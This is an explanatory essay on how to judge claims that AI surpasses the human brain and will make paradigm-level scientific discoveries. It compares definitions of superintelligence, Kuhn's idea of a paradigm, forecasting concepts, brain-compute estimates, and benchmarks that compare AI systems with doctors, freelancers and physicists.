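# Judging claims that AI surpasses the human brain and makes paradigm-level scientific discoveries: criteria, evidence and forecasts

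## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means an AI system that far exceeds people across virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have argued about both since the 1960s, and for most of that time they treated them as distant prospects. In 2026 the debate shifted to current AI systems, which solved famous open problems in mathematics. In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof, produced with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Leaders of the largest AI companies began to say publicly that their systems had overtaken the best human minds or were about to. This claim often comes with a prediction that AI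 will make scientific discoveries on the scale of Einstein's relativity.

### Three statements from late 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an oil industry conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 that AI had begun the year mostly behind "our smartest scientist" and that "now it's mostly smarter than them". That is the wording in The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, quotes him as saying "scientists". The plural changes the comparison from the single best individual to the leading scientists as a group. "Mostly" is even less precise, since it could mean on most tasks or in most fields. Altman names no test in either report.

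Landymore treats the remark as marketing and recalls that OpenAI drew a good deal of mockery in 2025 for promoting its GPT-5 model as having PhD-level intelligence. Landymore concedes that this claim came true in 2026, "sort of". OpenAI sells what Altman was praising, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't show that he is wrong.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further on 22 November, writing on X that "superintelligence is arriving". He was reacting to Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge's announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's model Claude. The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) has the longest extracts from the post. Wang wrote that nothing humanity has done compares with this proof in sheer intellectual strength, and that AI research is "certainly much less intellectually demanding". He concluded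 that the models will be intelligent enough to automate AI research and to speed up biology, economics and weapons research. The remaining obstacles, he wrote, are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Lichtenberg, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, 2026).

This argument works only if a system that can do the hardest tasks can also do all the easier ones. Chess programs have been a counterexample for decades, since no human can beat them but they cannot write a letter. Wang has a partial answer, because Claude is a general-purpose model and the chess programs were not. But mathematicians can check a proof at their desks, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow, a difference Wang acknowledges by using the word "experimentation".

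According to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Wang also wrote that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The number cannot be a measurement, because a ratio requires a scale with a true zero and no such scale exists for intelligence. Only the claim "in every field" can be checked. Wang was describing a system he fears, and he did not say that Meta has one.

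His post also shows how second-hand reports can misrepresent such claims. The News International printed "ASI is inevitable" as Wang's own view, but he was arguing the opposite. Lichtenberg quotes the full sentence, in which Wang gives those words as an example of "lazy thinking within the AI industry".

On 1 December, Altman spoke again, at an Amazon Web Services conference in Las Vegas. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and able to help discover new science. This is a news agency's paraphrase, so we can't rely much on its exact wording. "New science" could mean anything from a better enzyme to a new theory of gravity.

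### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

In the United States, "super intelligence" has gained a second meaning unrelated to capability. In an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order sets no capability threshold. It adopts by reference the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, as Inside the Suits notes in *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

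On the government's own site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the term covers school lessons, faster permits for data centres and the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science. The site now describes the Genesis Mission as an "SI-for-Science initiative", although the programme dates from November 2025, ten months before the order. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI".

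A federal press release that credits "super intelligence" with a discovery may be about ordinary software. Official use of the phrase is not evidence that a system has reached any particular level of capability. A bet that "the US government will recognise superintelligence" would already be open to dispute unless its terms were defined.

### Four claims in one sentence

A typical prediction is that "ASI will surpass the human brain and make paradigm-level breakthroughs by 2035." This sentence makes four claims, and any one of them can turn out false even if the other three come true.

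1. The system exceeds people, meaning that it does better than some stated group of humans at work that matters.
2. It does so generally, across nearly all cognitive work.
3. It makes discoveries that change a scientific field.
4. All of this happens by the stated date.

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, shows that a system can exceed people without being general. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. In a 2020 blind test, its predictions often came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement, and DeepMind later released predictions for about 200 million proteins. No person can make such predictions, but AlphaFold cannot do unrelated tasks such as summarising a newspaper article.

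Whether AlphaFold meets the claim about changing a field is more debatable. It changed the daily practice of structural biology, and its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But biologists had held since Christian Anfinsen's work in the 1960s and 1970s that a protein's sequence determines its shape. AlphaFold answered an existing question very well without changing that idea.

An AI system could in principle produce a scientific revolution without being smarter than the best people, since human brains have produced every one so far. A system could also outthink every living physicist and still overturn no theory, if the decisive experiment needed a particle accelerator that nobody can build. A forecast can also be right about what a machine will do and wrong about when. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world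 chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

Set against this list, the statements of late 2026 leave a lot open.

| Statement | Exceeds people | Generally | Changes a field | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2 November | Yes, top scientists, "mostly" | Unclear | Not claimed | Already |
| Wang, 22 November | Yes | Yes, "in every field" | Much faster research; no new paradigm mentioned | "Arriving", no year |
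| Altman, 1 December | Yes, anything known | Implied | "New science" of unstated size | Next class of models, no year |

None of the three contains the whole prediction. A reader who takes Altman's November remark as support for AI-made revolutions in physics is adding parts of the prediction that the remark doesn't include.

### What Kuhn meant by a paradigm

The phrase "paradigm-level" goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the American historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. For Kuhn, a paradigm is the set of shared concepts, problems and standards within which a scientific field works. Most research is what he called normal science, which means solving puzzles that arise within the paradigm, using methods that meet its standards. Occasionally a result doesn't fit the paradigm. Kuhn called this an anomaly, and scientists usually set it aside or adjust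 the theory to account for it. If anomalies accumulate or contradict something central to the paradigm, the field may enter a crisis and may come out of it with a different paradigm, a change Kuhn called a scientific revolution.

The end of the ether is a useful example. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that light behaves as a wave, and they assumed that waves need a medium, as sound needs air. They called light's medium the ether. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so it should be moving through the ether, and light should take slightly different times to cover the same distance along the Earth's motion and across it.

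In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the difference. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, recombined them and watched the pattern of bright and dark fringes as they turned the apparatus. If the ether theory was right, the pattern should shift by about 2Lv²/(λc²) fringes, where L is the length of each arm, v the Earth's speed, λ the wavelength of the light and c its speed. With arms of 11 metres, v/c of 1/10,000 and a wavelength of roughly 550 nanometres, the predicted shift is 0.4 of a fringe. Michelson and Morley observed less than a twentieth of that shift.

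This was an anomaly, and physicists first tried to patch the theory. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz each proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion, by exactly the factor that would hide the expected effect. Lorentz later worked out a full set of equations relating measurements made at rest in the ether to those made in motion. This work was excellent normal science, and it kept the ether as part of the theory.

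Albert Einstein arrived at the same equations in 1905 from another direction. He assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and that all of them measure the same speed of light. The ether then became superfluous. The price was that two events which are simultaneous for one observer need not be simultaneous for another. (Historians disagree about how much the Michelson–Morley result influenced Einstein. Kuhn's scheme is tidier than the history.)

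This case is useful because Lorentz's theory and Einstein's gave the same predictions for the experiments of the day, so nobody could have told the revolutionary theory from the conservative one by comparing their accuracy. The theories differed in their concepts. How fast we move through the ether had been a central question of physics, but in Einstein's theory the question no longer made sense.

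A paradigm-level discovery replaces some of a field's basic concepts or standards rather than only solving a problem stated in them. This test is demanding, but a problem's difficulty does not determine whether its solution meets it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would answer a question that Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, in terms mathematicians already accepted. The proof might introduce ideas that reorganise number theory, but settling the conjecture would not by itself show that it had. Wang's case rests on how hard the problem was, which is relevant to whether AI exceeds people but much less so to whether it changes fields.

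The philosopher Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader of Kuhn, counted 21 different senses of "paradigm" in his book. Kuhn responded by distinguishing two senses, the whole body of commitments that a scientific community shares and the model problems from which students learn their field. Other critics objected that science changes more gradually than he allowed. Both objections matter when estimating the probability of a "paradigm shift", because two careful people can disagree about whether a given discovery was one.

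### The terms of a forecast

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. "May" could mean a probability of 2% or 60%, and someone deciding what to do would act very differently in the two cases. A probabilistic forecast gives a number instead, such as a 15% chance by the end of 2027. One outcome rarely proves such a number wrong, since events with a 15% chance do happen. With many forecasts, however, readers can check a forecaster's calibration, meaning whether the events the forecaster called 15% likely happened about 15% of the time.

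The probability of the full prediction is easier to estimate if the prediction is split into parts. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 90% chance that by 2035 an AI system exceeds the best people in some major science, a 70% chance that it does so generally if it does so at all, and a 60% chance that such a general system makes a paradigm-level discovery by then. The probability of the full prediction is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%, which is less likely than not even though each step is more likely than not.

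Those figures need the "if" because the three things tend to occur together, so a great discovery is more likely in a world that has a general superhuman system than it is overall. If the same person put the overall chance of a discovery at 40% and multiplied by that instead of the 60%, the answer would drop to 25%, which is too low by their own estimates.

AI forecasters often give a median date, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster whose median is 2034 may see only a 5% chance of the event happening in that particular year, so the median is not a prediction that it will happen then. Two forecasters can share a median and still disagree widely, if one sees a 2% chance by 2028 and the other 30%. A forecaster who thinks the event will probably never happen has no median date, so a survey that asks only for dates can leave out sceptics.

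The last basic term is the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. It gives forecasters a starting estimate before they look at the details of the case. If we count relativity and quantum mechanics as the two revolutions of twentieth-century physics, the rate is about 2% a year, and the chance of at least one in any five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or a little under 10%. Both figures are higher if we include revolutions in other sciences, such as plate tectonics in the 1960s.

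Neither count settles what to expect from AI, because both come from a world in which only people did the research. A very large supply of capable artificial researchers could push the rate well above anything in the record. AI pioneers' past predictions of human-level machines provide a different base rate, which favors caution. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. How much weight a forecaster should give each record depends heavily on exactly what the machine is supposed to be able to do.

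## Choosing a threshold for superintelligence

Published definitions of superintelligence set very different thresholds, so two people can agree about everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence. The oldest definition compares the system with the cleverest individual, while one of the newest compares it with an organisation the size of a whole research field.

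### The cleverest individual

Most later definitions of superintelligence build on the one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The words "all" and "any" make this a severe standard. An assessor would have to show that the machine far outperforms the best person in every intellectual activity, and a single barrister or comedian whom the machine couldn't match would refute the claim.

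Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that met Good's definition could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. The machines of 1965 were far from meeting it. Good considered them faster than people and more accurate at routine work, but less imaginative. His definition doesn't support Wang's step from one great proof to automated AI research, because an assessor would have to show that a machine is skilled at designing AI before saying it meets the definition.

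The philosopher Nick Bostrom also took the best individuals as his standard. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom names three of these fields, which are social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. "Practically" allows for a few gaps, though hardly in those three fields. Psychologists have no agreed test of general wisdom, so an assessor who applies the definition literally will struggle to complete the assessment.

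Including scientific creativity in the definition of superintelligence also changes both probabilities in a forecast. The hypothetical forecaster gave a general superhuman system a 60% chance of making a paradigm-level discovery. If a system must be more creative in science than the best scientists to count as superhuman, 60% looks low, but the forecaster also has to lower the chance that such a system will exist by 2035. Adjusting only one of these probabilities before multiplying them will give the wrong result.

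Bostrom does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. He notes that you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His definition allows any hardware, so a network of computers could qualify. A thousand AI agents that jointly prove a theorem over a weekend are harder to classify, since they may resemble a company more than a mind.

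Bostrom had changed the wording of his definition by the time of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The survey paper *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the later version, in which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version no longer mentions the best brains, so "humans" could mean typical adults or leading specialists. An assessor has to decide which group to use, because a system could greatly exceed a typical adult in a hundred subjects and still perform worse than a specialist in every one of them.

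### Percentiles and the share of tasks

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) rate AI systems on performance and generality, using a series of levels instead of a single threshold. The lowest performance level for an AI system is roughly that of an unskilled person. The next three require a system to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and the top level requires it to outperform 100% of humans. They call a general system at the top level artificial superintelligence (ASI). The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people.

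The last step, from the 99th percentile to outperforming everyone, is bigger than it looks. In a profession with 100,000 members, 1,000 people can still outperform a system at the 99th percentile, and they probably include many of those who make the important discoveries.

To count as general, a system has to reach a given performance level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but Morris and colleagues specify neither the tasks nor the share a system must pass. They expect that share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. Showing that a system falls short is therefore much easier than showing that it qualifies. A critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, while a supporter needs a broad benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. The paper describes what such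 a benchmark should look like but doesn't provide one.

The ladder also has only two columns, narrow and general. The review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and sort AI agents into five levels of generality instead. Five levels suit real systems better, since a model that handles all of mathematics and programming but little else is neither as narrow as AlphaFold nor fully general. However, a forecaster using them must also choose how general a system has to be to count as superintelligent.

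### A score for every possible task

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that an intelligent agent achieves its goals in many different environments. Their score adds up an agent's results in all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

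- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score, and π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything seen and done so far and picks the next action.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
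- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

An environment can be very simple. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, it tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent does best by always guessing one head. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

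The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of description, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth and a 20-bit environment about one millionth. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a crude program that just keeps a table of which action has earned the best reward after each observation.

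Nobody can compute the score, because no program can compute K for every input. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings of 0s and 1s in order and print the first whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. But that short program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Finding a description gives an upper limit on K, but in general we can't rule out a shorter one. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original definition as purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

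The score has a true zero, so Wang's "1000x smarter" would be a meaningful ratio on it. But no agent can score above 1, so people would have to score 0.001 or less for the claim to hold, and we cannot compute what people score.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's report on what might follow human-level AI, says it doesn't use Legg and Hutter's score literally, although both are among its 14 authors. It takes from the score the idea that intelligence forms a continuum, with AGI as one region and ASI well above it. At the far end is AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score and that no computer can run exactly. *From AGI to ASI* argues that the precise position of the thresholds on a continuum matters less than a large gap between them.

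This is reasonable for a report about how AI might get from AGI to ASI, but forecasters need a threshold to get a yes or no answer by a certain date. Genewein and colleagues also consider scoring only tasks of present and future human interest, since most computable environments are of no use to anyone. That restriction again raises the question of which tasks to include.

### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

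The same report does propose a threshold, although it calls its definitions informal. It defines AGI as a system that performs at the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than such groups and in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

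On the lowest reading, the human group consists of 10,000 experts working for ten years, or 100,000 expert-years. With 90,000 experts, the total is 900,000 expert-years. The system must outperform the group within one year. At an assumed $150,000 per expert-year, the smaller group would cost $15 billion.

Few human projects are that large. About 3,000 scientists sign the papers of ATLAS, one of the two experiments that found the Higgs boson in 2012, and ten years of their full-time work would come to 30,000 expert-years. The Riemann hypothesis has probably received much less. If 50 mathematicians had worked on nothing else in each of the 167 years since Riemann stated it, they would have spent 8,350 expert-years. Mathematicians did not solve the problem, but nobody knows whether 100,000 expert-years would have been enough. The proof is strong evidence that an AI system can beat the best individuals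 at a very hard task, but much weaker evidence that it can beat DeepMind's imaginary organisation.

Expert-years measure effort, but performance doesn't rise in proportion to effort. Ten thousand mathematicians do not think ten thousand times as well as one. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare AI with the best possible human arrangement, whether a large team or one genius working alone, so their bar is never lower than the best individual's performance on the same problem.

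The 2010 cutoff keeps the threshold fixed as better tools make people more capable. Without it, people could in the extreme case pass any test by building an ASI and letting it do the work. In the report's judgment, ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

But fixing the date gives the system the benefit of later discoveries. Biologists developed CRISPR gene editing in 2012, so a system that had only read about it would start far ahead of the 2010 group on many problems in genetics. An assessor would have to favour problems where later knowledge helps little.

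Nobody can assemble the group either, so we have to estimate its performance. One workable substitute would be to list problems that large fields tried and failed to solve throughout the 2010s, and see whether the system solves most of them within a year each. The list would have to cover many subjects, because repeated success in mathematics alone would be little evidence of ability in medicine or economics.

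Genewein and colleagues leave room between AGI and ASI for a system that matches human experts across a broad range of subjects without surpassing them. They concede that this would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, since no person has such a range. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building such systems, defines "full" AGI as a machine that performs at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks. It reserves "superintelligence" for abilities beyond those of large collections of top experts combined. The same machine could therefore be AGI by the essay's definition and something close to ASI by that of Genewein and colleagues.

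### When people no longer help

The DeepMind report also describes a stricter test, which it calls the "human obsolescence" definition. A system would count as an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of people.

Chess shows how far apart the two standards can be. Eight years after Deep Blue's victory, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Computers had already surpassed the best individual player, but people could still improve on a computer's play.

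Genewein and colleagues caution that this definition could set a much higher bar than their own, because people may go on using AI to increase their abilities long after AI has passed them. They reject the definition because it invites the mistaken conclusion that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no more thinking to a powerful ASI, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile.

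This objection applies more to the name than to the test. The test is practical because an assessor can give the same problems to the system alone and to the system with a team of experts, without having to imagine an organisation from 2010. But the comparison shows nothing if the problems are so easy that the system solves all of them with or without the experts.

### Counting the brain's operations

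"Surpasses the human brain" can also refer to the brain as a physical object. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in this sense in a 1997 article on military technology, which contains the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence". He defined the term as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", and added that they must be able to reason with general knowledge and replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations. Morris and colleagues object to the comparison with the brain, pointing out that today's language models perform well without learning in a human-like way.

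The usual way to compare a brain with a computer is to estimate how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what the brain does. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ nerve cells by 5,000 synapses (connections between cells) per cell, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. This gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier estimated 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina, whose work computers could already imitate.

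Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for the most thorough estimate, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* His main method multiplies the number of signals that cross synapses each second, roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, by the 1 to 100 operations he allows for reproducing the effect of each signal. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. He stresses that the science is far from settled.

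Current hardware covers most of this range. NVIDIA lists its Rubin processor at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of them at 1.6 × 10²⁰. The fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list, China's LineShine, reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ on the list's standard test, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

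| Hardware | Brains, at 10¹³ operations per second each | Brains, at 10¹⁵ | Brains, at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin processor | 400 | 4 | 0.04 |
| LineShine | 220,000 | 2,200 | 22 |
| Site with 40,000 Rubin processors | 16 million | 160,000 | 1,600 |

A single processor thus matches 400 brains at the low end of the range and a twenty-fifth of a brain at the high end. If the true figure for the brain were 10²¹, the whole site would fall short of one brain. The number format also matters, because the same Rubin processor performs only 3.3 × 10¹³ operations per second on 64-bit numbers.

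Even an exact match in operations per second would not be evidence of ability, because a processor does as many when it multiplies random numbers as when it runs the best AI model. Bostrom correctly predicted that the fastest supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. IBM's BlueGene/L passed the first mark in 2005 and its Summit passed the second in 2018, but neither machine could do a schoolchild's homework.

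A machine with enough computing power still needs the right software. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating that many cells takes little computing power today, yet when Carlsmith was writing, no one had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. In machine learning, the software comes from training, which can take vastly more computation than running the finished system. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. A machine that can perform more than enough operations can also be limited by its memory or by how fast data moves in and out of it.

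The comparison also fails in the other direction, because a chess program on a phone beats the world champion with a small fraction of the operations in the table. The hardware figures weaken the argument that computers are too slow for superintelligence, but they can't support a claim that it has arrived.

### The brain as a standard of generality

In an interview at Google's developer conference in May 2025, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, argued that the human brain is the natural reference point for generality because it is the only evidence we have that general intelligence is possible. He meant the brain as a type of machine, not any one person's brain. A general system would have to be able to do the whole range of things people have done with that type of brain, including what Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie did.

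Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which the Legg–Hutter score measures. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

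The theoretical part of this reply is weak, because a 1980s home computer could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory. The historical part is stronger. People invented chess and modern science with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, and no other known system has shown such a range without people to set it up.

Applying Hassabis's standard means checking whether a system could have invented chess, not only whether it can play. His standard is much higher than the one his company's researchers use to define AGI, which is the median person. Because his standard includes Einstein's abilities, a system that met it could already make a paradigm-level discovery. A reader who sees "AGI" in a Google DeepMind statement needs to know which standard the speaker means.

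### One system, several verdicts

None of these definitions limits what the system may cost to run. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing costs fall fourfold a year, a rate they consider conservative, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Two forecasters who agree on every fact could therefore put the arrival of superintelligence ten years apart if only one of them requires that an ordinary laboratory be able to afford it. Forecasting projects such as LEAP and the AI Futures Project also use their own thresholds, so their dates may not be comparable.

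Consider as an example a hypothetical system that clearly beats every living person at 95 out of 100 kinds of cognitive work, including all the sciences. At the other five, which are social tasks such as negotiating and comforting the bereaved, it is about as good as a typical professional. On very large problems it achieves in one year what 2,000 coordinated experts would achieve in ten. Scientists who work with it still improve its results, and each large problem costs $100 million in computing.

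| Definition | Has to beat | Breadth | Margin | Speed and cost | The imagined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" | No requirement | Fails on the social tasks |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field, social skills included | "Much smarter" | No requirement | Fails on social skills |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | No requirement | Passes if "humans" means typical adults |
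| Legg and Hutter | Nobody; a score with no threshold | All computable environments | None | No requirement | No verdict, since nobody can compute the score |
| Morris and colleagues, ASI | 100% of humans | Most non-physical tasks | Any | No requirement | Passes if 95% of tasks is enough |
| Keep the Future Human | Large collections of top experts combined | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Beyond" | No requirement | Depends on whether 2,000 is "large" |
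| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of experts for ten years with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks and domains | "Reliably" | About 10 times faster; no cost limit | Fast enough, but fails on the size of the group |
| Genewein and colleagues, stricter version | The same system with people helping | General intelligence | People add virtually nothing | No requirement | Fails |
| Brain's operations per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | None | Any | Speed only | Passes, as any large data centre would |

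If the system learned to negotiate and console far better than anyone alive, it would then meet Good's definition and Bostrom's 1998 definition without having improved at science. If it instead grew from the equivalent of 2,000 experts to that of 50,000, it would reach the scale that DeepMind's researchers have in mind, but Good's definition would still exclude it. The second change matters far more for a forecast about scientific revolutions, which is a good reason to choose a threshold that compares the system with a whole research field.

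## Comparing a system with people

Real comparisons between AI systems and people are far smaller than the one DeepMind's researchers imagine. They use a few dozen doctors or freelancers, or only an expert's estimate of how long a job takes. A result such as "83% against 36%" therefore depends on the organisers' choices about which people to recruit and on what terms, which tasks to set, how many tries to count and what spending limit to set for the AI system.

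### Which people, and with what help

A study of medical diagnosis that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 shows how much the choice of people to compare a system with matters. Microsoft AI announced the study under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue about them and decide which test to order next. The researchers tried it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each simulated case, the participant asks questions and orders tests, then commits to a diagnosis. The benchmark measures spending as well as accuracy, according to *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's account of an earlier version.

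MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly. General physicians got 22% right without reference material and 36% with textbooks and web search, according to Park (2026) in the Korean report *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"). Park leads with the larger ratio, 3.7 to one. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes the tool as "more than twice as accurate", which fits the comparison with doctors who had textbooks and web search. In the 2025 version of the comparison, the 21 American and British doctors had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues to consult and scored 19.9% against MAI-DxO's 85%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

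The doctors with textbooks are the fairer comparison, because working doctors have textbooks, but they are probably still the wrong group for these cases. Park relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams, while the doctors in the study were internists and general practitioners. The result is good evidence that MAI-DxO beats a generalist working alone on rare diseases. We don't yet know whether it beats a good hospital team, which is the least that most definitions of superintelligence require. The lead was smaller on emergency department cases, at 80% against 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

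Small differences in test conditions can also change human scores. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of questions about pictures, varied how people saw the picture and the question. For a typical item, the share of people who gave the most common answer ranged from 75% to 86%, depending on the presentation. Pay matters too, since someone who earns the same for a wrong answer has little reason to check it.

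*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of pay by using 240 finished freelance projects that clients really bought, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project took the freelancer about 29 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but the best of these agents still falls short of a single paid professional on most projects.

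### Which tasks, and who picked them

Medical journals tend to print unusual cases that ended in a definite diagnosis. A system that does well on these cases could still suspect a rare disease in every patient with a cough, and a test without healthy patients would not detect this error.

In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists asked leading specialists for unpublished problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to guess. To avoid a slanted selection, they kept problems that AI could solve. A world expert could solve most of the final 50 problems in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run its own code, solved 49. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, solved 27. Each agent had only one run, so luck could have shifted these scores a little.

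These are research calculations, but not the most important part of research. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed the parameters. Chandra and colleagues call such problems "turn-the-crank", and they had advised contributors to publish any important results instead of donating them. They also point out that before a physicist can calculate anything, somebody has to build a theory, find a good question to ask of it and turn that question into something one can calculate. In their experience, current agents have poor taste in problems, though they admit they haven't measured this. A score of 98% is strong evidence that a system calculates better than most physicists, but only weak evidence that it is better at physics.

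No group of people attempted the 50 problems either. The comparison relies instead on the contributors' sense of how hard their own problems are. A single physicist would have done badly, because a specialist in black holes is unlikely to know even the vocabulary of a problem about fluid flow. The natural comparison is with the whole panel of contributors, each working on a problem from their own field.

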